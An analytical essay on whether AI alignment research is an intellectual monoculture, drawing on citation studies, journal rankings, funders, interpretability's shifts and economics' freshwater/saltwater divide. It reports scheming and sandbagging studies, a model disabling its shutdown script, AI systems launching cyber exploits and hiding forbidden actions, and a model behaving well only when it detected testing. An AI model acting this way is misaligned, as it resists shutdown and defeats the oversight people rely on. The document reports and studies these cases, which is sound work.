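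One measure that Larivière and colleagues used, the Herfindahl index, is also sensitive to growth in the literature. The index, which Evans used too, is the sum of each paper's squared share of citations. If 100 papers share the citations equally, the index is 0.01, and if 200 do, it is 0.005. It can therefore halve when a literature doubles in size, even if nobody reads more widely. Larivière and colleagues also reported the share of papers needed to reach 80% of citations, which avoids this problem, although longer reference lists could raise that share.

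Larivière and colleagues had no data on online access and admitted they could not rule out that it concentrates citations, but they argued that any such effect must be marginal or an artifact, since most journals were online by then and concentration had fallen. This is a fair objection to the size of Evans's estimate. If five years of access cut the number of articles cited in a typical journal by two-thirds, it would be strange for the overall figures to show no sign of it. Journals also chose when to go online, and those that moved early may have been changing in other ways. It seems likely that online access narrowed citation somewhat within particular journals and specialties, but that citations across science as a whole did not become concentrated on fewer papers.

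Even if Evans's estimate is right, researchers can cite fewer papers without taking fewer approaches. Members of two rival schools may cite the same famous paper, one to build on it and the other to attack it. Both datasets also end by 2007, when researchers were still getting used to search engines and could not yet ask an AI system which papers to read.

### How a journal ranking changes what people work on

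The argument about rankings is that they influence which projects researchers choose. For example, a young economist may have about six years to earn tenure and time for one more big project. She could test a standard model on new data, or she could build a computer simulation of a market in which people follow rules of thumb. She thinks the simulation would teach her more. But her department will judge her mostly by how many papers she has in five journals, and she doubts that their editors regard simulations as proper economics. She could easily publish the simulation in a specialist journal, but that would do little for her tenure case, so she tests the standard model.

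The effect is hard to measure because no editor has rejected anything in this story, and the simulation she never built appears in no database. It may also grow over time. People who guess right about the editors get tenure, train students and become editors themselves, while those who guess wrong are more likely to leave.

Having five journals instead of one helps her only if their editors disagree. If each editor independently had a 20% chance of liking the simulation, she would have a 67% chance of placing it somewhere. If they all apply the same standard, the second editor will nearly always make the same decision as the first, and her chance stays close to 20%.

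Heckman and Moktan (2020), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, tested how much the top five journals matter to economists' careers. They followed the job histories of tenure-track economists at the top 35 American departments and surveyed young economists about what they thought counted. Papers in the top five strongly influenced who got tenure and how quickly, and the survey answers agreed. Heckman and Moktan also found that a substantial share of influential papers appeared in other journals, which counts against the objection that departments are only rewarding good work. They concluded that the list is far from reliable as a test of talent, and they think relying on it "incentivizes careerism over creativity".

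This shows that young economists have a strong reason to please the editors of five journals, but not that those editors want the same thing. One of the five is the *Journal of Political Economy*, which published Chicago economists when the rest of the profession ignored them. If the editors' tastes differed from journal to journal, the five could support several schools of thought, so the argument also needs evidence that highly ranked journals favor one kind of work.

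Some of that evidence comes from *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2011), which compared three British centers for innovation studies with three leading British business schools. Innovation studies draws on several social sciences to explain how new technologies arise and spread. The innovation centers were more interdisciplinary by several measures, and the top journals in the Association of Business Schools' ranking covered a narrower range of disciplines than the lower ones, so the business schools scored higher on that ranking. Citation counts for the two groups' articles did not support the business schools' lead.

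The comparison covers only six organizations, and four of its five authors worked at a science-policy unit in Sussex that such rankings could hurt. Rafols and colleagues summarize earlier research on peer review in general, which had mixed results. Reviewers of proposals to the American National Science Foundation gave interdisciplinary projects slightly lower grades, but a study of 185 physics programs in the Netherlands found no bias. A belief in bias can also change what people work on, even if it is wrong, and the belief was common. In a survey of more than 5,500 people about the British government's 1996 assessment of university research, 51% of researchers thought the assessment discouraged interdisciplinary work and 24% thought it encouraged it. Among heads of department, who decide whom to hire, the figures were 68% and 15%.

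Those British assessments come closest to testing what happens when a government ties money to such judgments. They began in 1986 and grade each department's research, and public funding depends on the grades. The panels did not formally use journal rankings in 2008, but according to research that Rafols and colleagues cite, the ranks of the journals in which a department published predicted its grade better than anything else. University managers noticed this and began using the rankings to plan.

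In *The UK Research Assessment Exercise and the narrowing of UK economics*, Lee, Pham and Gu (2013) described a resulting loop in which departments that publish in the favored journals get better grades and more money, which they spend on hiring people who publish in the same journals. According to Times Higher Education's *REF 'risks narrowing economics'*, those journals made up a "Diamond list" that typically favored mainstream theories, and the funding ended up in about a dozen departments. Lee and his coauthors argued that, because of this loop, British departments had gradually got rid of heterodox economists since 1992, such as Marxists and others who reject the mainstream's basic methods, and the remaining mainstream economists had become more alike.

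Lee, who called himself heterodox, was describing the defeat of his own side. His earlier survey with Sandra Harley reached similar conclusions from 380 economists' answers, though Times Higher Education noted that the two admitted the sample was not representative. Later research on the 2014 assessment supports part of his account. *The Research Excellence Framework 2014*, which covered economics, business, politics and history, found that a small group of journals dominated departments' submissions. LSE's *The REF's singular focus on excellence limits academic diversity* (2021) reports that hardly any papers from heterodox journals went to the economics panel and that more went to the business and politics panels.

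One possible innocent explanation for the economics panel is that mainstream economists won the argument, much as deep learning displaced other kinds of AI partly because it worked. But heterodox research continued, and some universities still thought it worth submitting under business and politics. The assessment may therefore have moved some of the variety to other departments instead of eliminating it, though economics students would still have fewer people around them to challenge their textbooks. Measuring the assessment's effect would require comparing Britain with similar countries that kept funding separate from grades.

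### AI tools and the range of topics

AI tools could have a similar effect to rankings, because they too reward individual scientists for choices that may be bad for the field. The largest study of this question appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In an early version, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI, from older statistical learning methods to chatbots, and found about 311,000.

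The scientists who used AI published three times as many papers per year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. These differences may partly reflect which scientists choose to use AI, although AI users still did better when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another language model to place every paper in a space where similar papers lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured how widely each batch was spread. The typical batch of AI papers was 4.63% less spread out than a batch of papers without AI. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people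 were building on the same result without noticing each other's work.

Hao and colleagues looked for the reason and found that scientists used AI more on topics with more available data. A topic's popularity and its priority for funders had almost no bearing on how much they used it. AI needs training data, so AI work concentrates on topics that already have it. Questions about origins may therefore get less attention, because little data about them often survives.

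These findings compare AI papers with other papers, so they don't show that whole fields have narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. If a field publishes 1,000 varied papers a year and then adds eight AI papers on one topic, the original 1,000 still cover as much ground as before. The field becomes narrower only if scientists write AI papers instead of others they would have written. That could well happen as AI use grows, and the share of papers that use AI has already risen more than tenfold since 1980 in all six disciplines, but the 4.63% figure doesn't measure whether AI papers are replacing others. Papers that use the same tools also share vocabulary, which might make their topics look more alike than they are. Hao and colleagues say that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

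*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were on average more novel and more cited. The effect depended on how scientists used AI, and those who adapted it creatively to their own subject did well on citations and on one of the novelty measures. These findings are compatible with research becoming more alike, because if a hundred teams apply a new tool to the same public database, each paper may be novel compared with earlier work but still very similar to the other ninety-nine.

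The two main studies that find narrowing also share an author, James Evans, who helped lead the work on AI tools and now has posts at both the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute. The studies use different data and methods, but together they are slightly weaker evidence than two fully independent studies would be.

### Who plays the editor in alignment research

None of these studies measured alignment research. Hao and colleagues left out computer science because they wanted to study scientists who use AI rather than those who develop it. Whether the ranking argument applies to alignment therefore depends on whether the field has something that works like the top five journals.

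Journals have little influence over alignment research. Researchers usually post their papers online as preprints, and many also publish on web forums such as the AI Alignment Forum, where colleagues comment within days. Those at frontier labs need to satisfy their employer more than they need a publication record. But doctoral students and university staff still need papers at the big machine learning conferences. Reviewers there tend to expect experiments, so people who want academic jobs have a reason to avoid mathematical work such as agent foundations.

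Open posting helps unpopular approaches survive. Researchers can share a strange idea without first convincing an editor that it counts as computer science, just as Santa Fe's economists could print their own working papers. For such approaches, this is an advantage over economics.

But being able to publish doesn't guarantee being read, and forums may worsen the problem Evans worried about. He pointed to research on websites and citations suggesting that nearly random differences in quality grow once people can see one another's choices. Readers of a print journal couldn't see how many people had admired each article, but a forum shows votes next to the title, and a newcomer can learn in an afternoon which ideas the community respects. This might save newcomers from repeating old mistakes, but it might also lead them to adopt the community's views before thinking for themselves.

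Funders are probably the closest equivalent to the editors of the top five journals, at least for researchers who depend on grants, but they decide earlier. An author can send a rejected paper to another journal or post it online, whereas research that a funder turns down may never happen. As with the five editors, having several funders gives an unusual proposal several chances only if they judge it differently from one another.

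Funders would also influence different parts of research than journal editors do. Economics editors share a standard of rigor, so they mostly affect methods. A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe will ask how a project would help, and the answer the donor expects depends on what the donor thinks will go wrong. Applicants who learn to give that answer may use varied methods but share the same assumptions.

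However, funders can deliberately support a variety of approaches. A donor who makes a hundred grants can give ten to projects that most experts dislike, whereas an editor who accepts a bad paper damages the journal. For example, a banker who had lost patience with economists funded the Santa Fe Institute's economics program. A single determined patron can therefore help or harm an unpopular approach more than a panel of careful reviewers can.

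There seems to be no study of alignment careers like Heckman and Moktan's, one that would follow people for years and check whose approval decided who stayed in the field. Such a study would be easier in one respect than it was for economics, because funders usually keep the proposals they reject, while the young economist's simulation left no record. Researchers could check whether the rejected proposals were more varied than the successful ones, and whether different funders turned down the same people.

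## Two views of alignment research: a monoculture, or agreement for good reasons

Without such a study, people who argue about whether alignment research is a monoculture have to rely on what they can see. The field is small, its members know one another, and many of them favor the same few research directions. Critics think the social ties explain the shared preferences. Defenders think that researchers agree less than outsiders suppose, or that they agree because they looked hard at the same problem. Both explanations fit how the field looks at any one time, so it is more useful to look at what researchers did when results disappointed them or circumstances changed.

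### The case that the field is a monoculture

Until recently most academics considered alignment a fringe subject, so the people who cared about it built their own system for training and paying researchers and publishing their work. Transformer argues that this system is fast but gives ideas too little scrutiny. A student can go through a training program such as MATS, win a grant, join a nonprofit and publish on a forum without having to persuade a skeptic. Besides sharing donors, these organizations exchange staff with one another and the labs. METR's founder and several of its researchers, for example, came from the frontier labs whose models it evaluates. It has also hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization linked to effective altruism.

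Outside review is scarce too. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual machine learning conferences. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Transformer acknowledges that conference review is slow and that overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. Still, even a mediocre outside reviewer may question assumptions that the authors' friends share.

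Frontier labs do review their researchers' papers, but not always for accuracy. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff read drafts closely, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. People avoided projects they expected the company to block. This pressure could also make research more alike, but it is commercial and would exist even without friendships in the field.

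Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a center for technology policy, tried to explain how the community sustains itself. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, which they think reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that dangerous AI is near makes an alignment career look urgent, and the people who take up that career write papers and forum posts that influence later forecasts. But they didn't set out to compare this community with others. Most sciences have recruiters, meeting places and prizes, so this description doesn't show that alignment researchers are unusually closed.

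Some critics worry more about what newcomers read. Established researchers often expect them to know Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some of Yudkowsky's essays before raising objections. This saves the researchers from repeatedly explaining why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI. But someone who first learned about the subject from a story about a machine that becomes superintelligent overnight may keep thinking in those terms, even if they disagree with the story.

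In 2026 some people in effective altruism added the argument that donors' main risk had changed from funding the wrong projects to missing the right ones, because far more money had become available. They also expect donors to keep missing the same kinds of project, because a grantmaker has to justify a grant before the work starts. An applicant can list what a grant for a better interpretability tool will produce, but can't say in advance what a group of people with very different outlooks will come up with.

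One of their own examples weakens this argument. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model, and the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting model was as capable as one that followed principles written by Anthropic's staff, and it showed less bias. The research was unusual and its outcome was unpredictable, but a frontier lab helped do it. It's also hard to know how many good ideas funders miss, since many of the proposals they turn down are bad.

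### The comparison with ape-language research

The most detailed criticism concerns research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Other researchers reported similar feats, and by 1978 many experts thought they would soon be able to talk to apes.

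Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was one of the enthusiasts. He hoped to take his own chimpanzee, Nim, to Africa as an interpreter. But he recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers and analyzed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. Perhaps Nim had learned only that enough signing eventually brought a treat. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the whole field.

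Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers who study AI scheming have repeated four of the ape researchers' mistakes. They rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their results in exaggerated terms. In one study of "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities, the researchers told the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This might only show that models follow instructions. Other studies order a model to reach a goal no matter what and then give it a conflicting order to shut down. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if a model wavered between two desserts because it was told to recommend one and given information that the other is better.

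Like Transformer, which quotes them, Summerfield and colleagues connect these faults to the community. They write that a "small set of overlapping authors" produced most of the papers, that these authors belong to a close group who expect very capable AI soon, and that worried people may read too much into alarming behavior. However, they don't count the authors, and the link between the social ties and the bad methods is only a plausible guess, since researchers without those ties could also forget a control condition. Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the wider field, so some of the scrutiny that critics say is missing came from inside it.

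Some people thought the paper put into words what many researchers had believed for years, while others privately thought it missed the point, according to *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*. A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized papers welcomed it and agreed with much of what it said about anecdotes and controls. This response was unlike the treatment of heretics that Armstrong complained of in Ostwald's school. The same researcher defended using single examples to find failures in safety training, because one bad case refutes the claim that a model always behaves well. The researcher also insisted that words such as "belief" and "intention" are the clearest way to describe what models do.

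Others in the field have since run the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated a model that sometimes disabled its own shutdown script while solving math problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it explicitly that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

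In other ways the comparison now looks less damaging. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was investigating AI systems that had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents don't make up for the weak experiments of earlier years, and each needs its own explanation. But they happened outside the contrived scenarios that Summerfield and colleagues objected to, whereas no ape turned out to have grammar. Alignment researchers may therefore be right even if they came to share their beliefs for social reasons.

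### The case that researchers agree for good reasons

Defenders of the field make three claims, each of which could be true without the others. They say that researchers differ more than critics notice, that agreement among people who reasoned independently is evidence for what they agree on, and that a field with little time should concentrate its effort.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the best source on how much researchers differ, interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found them more divided than an outsider might expect. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble current language models, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes control of the world, while two explicitly rejected it. They also disagreed about what mistakes the field had made, though common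 answers included insularity and too little independent thought.

The interviews probably exaggerate the variety of opinion, since the author chose people partly because their views differed. But they also understate it, because everyone interviewed took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. None of the interviewees came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and which did much of the early work on agent foundations, though several of them criticized its views.

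The experts agreed more about what to do than about what would happen. They were most excited about interpretability, tests of models' outward behavior, and research on governance. One reassuring explanation is that these kinds of research look useful under many different assumptions about the future. But people may instead choose fashionable projects whatever they believe, and then find a reason why their beliefs support them.

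Some researchers have answered the charge of monoculture by describing how they entered the field. One, who had previously worked at OpenAI, began working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*, even though they knew and disliked MIRI's approach. Another person in the same discussion noted that prominent researchers such as Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano know Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments but accept only parts of them. These examples show that newcomers don't have to accept all of these views, but not how many others tried to enter with different ideas and gave up.

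In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, an independent researcher, made the best-known argument that agreement is evidence. He studies how minds pick out objects, such as a water bottle, from an enormous amount of physical detail. He said that two other theorists, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, were working on basically the same problem, and that all three had come from "extremely different directions". He compared this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar features because they face similar conditions. He himself had come from biology and economics, where he thought he had already met the obstacles that AI researchers would run into.

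Such agreement is stronger evidence the more independently people reached it. Suppose a research direction has a 10% chance of being promising. A researcher who thinks it through alone has a 50% chance of choosing it if it is promising, and a 5% chance if it isn't. When one researcher chooses it, the chance that it's promising rises to about 53%. When three choose it independently, the chance rises to about 99%. But if two of them simply trust the third's judgment, their choices add no evidence and the chance stays at about 53%.

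Wentworth's three researchers fall somewhere in between. Wentworth had read Yudkowsky's essays in college, followed MIRI's research for years and attended its summer program in 2019. He admitted that he hadn't developed his views completely independently, but said that many people with similar exposure, including some MIRI employees, had not ended up agreeing with him. That is a fair reply, because exposure alone evidently isn't enough to produce his views. But the people who disagreed are also the reason that three who agree are weak evidence. To judge whether thoughtful people converge, someone would have to count those who started from equally different places and reached other conclusions.

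Wentworth also thought that people's views become more alike the longer they stay in the field. This might be because they learn more about the problem, or because those who disagree leave. Other defenders say that if someone has pursued an idea for years without persuading anybody to join them, it is probably not very productive. That's often true, but the same reasoning would have counted against Chicago's economists while the rest of the profession ignored them.

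If AI may become dangerous within a few years, the field doesn't have time to try everything. Nanda and colleagues think there is a substantial chance of human-level AI within two to five years, so they particularly value work that will be useful by then. They also doubt that researchers can tell whether a long-term project is making progress without practical results along the way. On this view, several groups working on the same approach may be a sign that the field has found something worth finishing.

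People who want more variety often assume the same short deadline. They argue that if the field has time for only one round of attempts, it should back approaches that would fail for different reasons. The disagreement depends partly on how much effort an approach needs before it produces anything. Suppose a field has twelve teams and three years, and each approach needs four teams for all three years. The field will finish nothing if every team tries something different, one approach if all twelve work on it, and three if they divide themselves evenly among three. So a short deadline is a good reason to drop some approaches, but not to keep only one.

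### Why interpretability grew

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer AI models, a little like working out what a program does without its source code. The podcast host Robert Wiblin said the area had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Critics see this growth as an example of a powerful company and its friends setting the direction of alignment research, while defenders think researchers are following a promising method.

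The critics' view draws heavily on *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted more interpretability research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks blamed the surge of interest in interpretability on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. *The Misguided Quest* makes a more cautious claim, in a single clause, that attention to interpretability should depend on its track record and not primarily on those sentiments. It gives no evidence that they caused the growth.

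Most of the article is about results. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that some "saliency maps", which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. They also describe a DeepMind team that spent months finding the components a large model used for one task, but those components worked less well when the team slightly changed the task's format. These failures are real, but Hendrycks also promotes a rival approach, representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual parts.

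Anthropic and the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, do have contact. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was moving to the company after almost seven years at the funder, to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Moves like this could lead a lab and a funder to share priorities. But his new job wasn't in interpretability, and his move doesn't show that Anthropic influenced any grant.

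Other explanations don't depend on a dominant donor. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two interpretability researchers quoted in Transformer, joked in 2024 that students needed advisors, funders needed grant recipients and there was free pizza. Nanda and colleagues admit that they and other interpretability researchers are drawn to fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques. Hendrycks and Hiscott also suspect that interpretability attracts people who like neat explanations. If so, these preferences could have made the field more uniform.

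Interpretability had also spread well beyond Anthropic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had authors from more than a dozen organizations, including Apollo Research, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. Working for different employers doesn't guarantee independent judgment, since some of the employers may share donors, or some of the authors may have learned the subject from the same people. But Anthropic's leaders would have had difficulty creating such broad interest by themselves.

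Defenders can point to some useful results. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on its Sonnet 4.5 model, the rate of misbehavior had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity associated with being tested, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This was a success for interpretability methods, but it came in 2025, when the subject was already popular, so the people who joined earlier were betting on what interpretability might do.

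The subsequent retreat is a better test of whether researchers respond to evidence. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that describe a model's activity using a small number of active features, which researchers hope will correspond to understandable concepts. At first the team measured how accurately these descriptions reproduced the original activity, and learned little about whether they were useful. It then tried more practical tasks. The team had predicted that detectors built from the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. On one task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, the tools did worse than a simple baseline.

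In March 2025 DeepMind announced it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. In December the team said it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and would use whatever methods helped with important safety problems, starting with the simplest. It still thought some researchers should pursue the ambitious version. Neel Nanda, a founder of the field, had become much more pessimistic, and Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

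The team had invested heavily in a method, tested it and then publicly admitted mistakes, which counts against the idea that researchers work on interpretability only because influential people like it. Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, and note that people outside the AI companies had recommended the same approach. Their denial is not strong evidence, because practical work does suit an employer. But the criticism had also been circulating inside the community. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, for instance, questioned whether interpretability research had the value claimed for it.

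Anthropic's team later moved in a similar direction. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that it had shifted from trying to fully understand models toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons differed from DeepMind's. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people can't rely as much on their written reasoning, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. The two companies also differed over tools. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described sparse autoencoders as valuable.

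The two teams were in contact, so their shifts are probably weaker evidence than two independent opinions, though stronger than one. Lindsey gave feedback on DeepMind's announcement, which used his team's work on Sonnet 4.5 as its main example. He did not agree with all of it. He thought fixed tasks were useful for checking a finding at the end, but not particularly helpful for guiding research along the way.

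### Why agent foundations declined

Agent foundations research declined while training on human feedback became standard practice. In the 2022 interview, Wentworth described MIRI as "kind of on ice" and said that neither Anthropic nor Redwood Research was trying to solve the core problems, such as what an agent is mathematically and how to tell what goals a physical system has. His remark was an outsider's aside about one organization, so it indicates only roughly when the decline began. It does show that the decline had started before ChatGPT made human feedback famous later that year.

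One explanation is that the evidence favored training. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, wrote that he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned", despite some problems. Experience also counted against the theorists' picture of AI. Wentworth had argued that people could never list everything they wanted from a powerful system. Someone asking for a rare material, for example, probably wouldn't think to forbid covering the earth in solar panels to get the energy. Today's chatbots usually account for such unstated wishes, and developers trained them to do so without a mathematical theory of agents. Some of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* also thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments.

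But good behavior from current models isn't a strong test of a theory about much more capable ones. Hubinger wrote his essay to explain why he remained very worried about future systems. Chatbots that understand why people would dislike a planet covered in solar panels have never had the power to create one. Training may have been the better choice for the models that existed, but the evidence so far doesn't settle whether agent foundations will be necessary later.

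Money is another possible explanation. Companies had a reason to pay for human feedback even if they cared nothing about alignment, because it made their chatbots more useful to customers. Agent foundations has no customers, and universities were unlikely to support it in their place because academics are under pressure to publish. The growth of work on training would therefore have reduced theory's share of the field even if nobody had changed their mind about theory.

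It is less clear that donors abandoned theory. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* is a public conversation between Wentworth and someone evaluating his application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in this area. The evaluator had liked much of his earlier work and wanted to understand the new proposal. One sympathetic evaluator doesn't show how donors treated theorists as a group. In 2022, however, Wentworth said that many people wanted to do independent research like his but didn't know where to start, and that the necessary skills were hard to explain. He didn't name money as the main obstacle.

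That problem makes the loss of host institutions seem more important. A theorist who already knows how to do the work can continue with a laptop and a few colleagues, as Wentworth did with help from online forums and shared offices in Berkeley. Teaching newcomers is harder without something like Chicago's workshops, and agent foundations may have had no equivalent after MIRI slowed down.

The closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute can't have started the decline, since it came about two years after Wentworth's remark. MIRI's slowdown came early enough, but it could have been a result of stalled research as much as a cause. Most likely, the success of language models drew people toward training, commercial demand reinforced the shift, and a lack of places to learn theory made it harder for theory to recover, none of which required anyone to refute agent foundations.

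The decline also makes it harder to treat agreement as evidence. Wentworth says people who spend longer in the field tend to move toward his view that its core problems are conceptual, but most of the field has moved toward experiments on existing models. Someone could therefore cite the agreement of experienced theorists as evidence for agent foundations, or the agreement of a much larger number of people as evidence against it.

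### Telling justified agreement from conformity

Asking researchers why they hold their views won't show whether they agree for good reasons, because a conformist can usually repeat the good arguments. Early in Terrace's project, his enthusiasm for ape language would have looked much like anyone else's. He later set himself apart by changing his mind when he counted the signs, even though he had hoped for the opposite result.

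In alignment, it would be most useful to observe a similar moment, when the evidence conflicts with a researcher's interests. Before starting, a group could write down which result would persuade it to abandon its approach. If that result arrives and the group changes course while its funder still likes the approach, its earlier agreement with the funder was probably based on evidence. If the group explains the result away but drops the approach a year later, when the funder loses interest, it was probably conforming.

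DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders comes close to passing this test, but the researchers' employer stood to benefit from more practical work. It would be better evidence if a nonprofit publicly gave up on a method that its main donor was still eager to fund.

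## Whether research schools differ measurably, and whether place is the cause

Schools of thought are hard to measure in a field as small and young as alignment. They are easier to measure in economics, where researchers have discussed their rival camps for half a century and left a large citation record. Önder and Terviö, in *Is Economics a House Divided?*, trace the camps' names to the Stanford economist Robert Hall. In the 1970s he called one group of macroeconomists "freshwater" because its leaders worked near the Great Lakes (Robert Lucas at Chicago, Thomas Sargent at Minnesota and Robert Barro at Rochester). Freshwater economists usually assumed that people have rational expectations about the future and that free markets work well. Their "saltwater" rivals, mostly at universities on the coasts, were closer to Keynes and more willing to let governments intervene.

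If the camps are real, economists in different camps should cite different work or hold different beliefs. Researchers have found a modest division in citations but disagree about whether there is one in beliefs.

### Looking for schools in citations

Önder and Terviö looked for the division without assuming where it lay. They used articles from 102 economics journals between 1990 and 2010 to measure how often authors at each university cited authors at every other university. Each article counted as one unit, split equally among its references, so a paper with 20 references, four of them to Harvard authors, added 0.2 units to Harvard's count. They excluded citations within a university because these would make any group look more close-knit than it is.

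Everybody cites Harvard a lot, so a large number of citations from MIT to Harvard means little by itself. What matters is whether MIT cites Harvard more than other universities do. If the others send an average of 8% of their outside citations to Harvard and MIT sends 11%, the deviation is three percentage points. For any way of dividing the universities into two groups, the strength of the division is

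*Q* = the sum of (actual share − expected share) over all pairs in the same group.

All the deviations add up to zero, so a division with a high *Q* also has unusually few citations between the groups. Önder and Terviö had a computer try all 92,378 ways to divide the 20 most influential universities into two groups of ten, and kept the division with the highest *Q*.

The winning grouping was much like the one people had long described informally. It had Harvard, MIT, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford in one group and Chicago, Minnesota, Rochester, Northwestern and Pennsylvania in the other. Two universities had an average of 13.67 citation units between them if they were in the same group and 11.76 if they were in different groups, a difference of about 16%.

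Anyone who tries 92,378 divisions will find one that looks good, even in random data. Önder and Terviö therefore ran the same search on 10,000 simulated networks, in which each university was cited as often as in real life, but by universities chosen at random. None of these networks had a division with as high a *Q* as the real one. But in 5% of them, the best division produced a gap of at least 8.5%. So the division is real, although choosing the best of so many probably exaggerates its size.

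The evidence that economics has exactly two camps is weaker, because Önder and Terviö's search could only divide universities into two groups of equal size. They also tried two standard methods that can return any number of groups. Both methods put the top 12 universities in one group and did the same with the top 16, but the two methods disagreed about the top 20.

The division lasted among the top 16 universities, where the two groups had the same members in every ten-year window from 1990 to 2010. Önder and Terviö found that the gap shrank from 18.9% in the first window to 13.7% in the last. At that pace, it would have taken roughly another thirty years to disappear. The economist Gregory Mankiw, however, had written in 2006 that the division was already over by the 1990s, as its protagonists retired.

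They also repeated the search within nine fields of economics, using the four leading journals and the 16 most influential universities in each. The last column of the table gives the share of simulated networks that had an equally strong division.

| Field | Extra citations within a group | Simulations with as strong a division |
|---|---|---|
| Econometrics | 40.8% | under 0.1% |
| Macroeconomics | 32.6% | under 0.1% |
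| Public economics | 31.7% | 2.7% |
| Growth and development | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| International economics | 18.8% | 18.4% |
| Labor economics | 17.3% | 11.2% |
| Microeconomic theory | 13.8% | 2.5% |
| Industrial organization | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| Finance | 2.8% | 19.1% |

Macroeconomics, where the names began, has one of the strongest divisions, but the strongest is in econometrics, the study of statistical methods for economic data. It is hard to see how politics would explain that division, and the groups differ from those in macroeconomics, with MIT and Harvard on opposite sides. A gap in citations can therefore come from specialization or from who hires whom, and need not mean that two groups see the economy differently.

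The names are also misleading as geography, since New York University and UCLA fell into the freshwater group and Michigan into the saltwater group. Önder and Terviö concluded that a purely geographical explanation would not work. Terviö had earlier found the same two groups in data on which universities hire one another's new PhDs, so some economists may just be citing their old teachers and colleagues. Even Chicago was close to neutral. By the end of the period it cited saltwater universities relatively more than the average institution did, though this is partly because the method ignores Chicago's citations to itself, and Chicago is by far the most cited freshwater university.

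### Asking economists for their opinions

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, looked for camps in economists' beliefs. They used a weekly panel, run by the University of Chicago's business school, in which prominent economists said whether they agreed with a statement about a current economic question. The panel had equal numbers from the top seven departments. On 80 questions from the panel's first year or so, only 6% of the answers contradicted the consensus.

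This figure depends on a generous definition of consensus, in which people who answer "uncertain" don't count as disagreeing. For example, when asked whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would add at least 1% to growth in 2012, 41% of the panel were uncertain and 54% disagreed, which Gordon and Dahl counted as a consensus. When they counted every answer that differed from the most common one as dissent, the overall share of dissenting answers rose to 30%.

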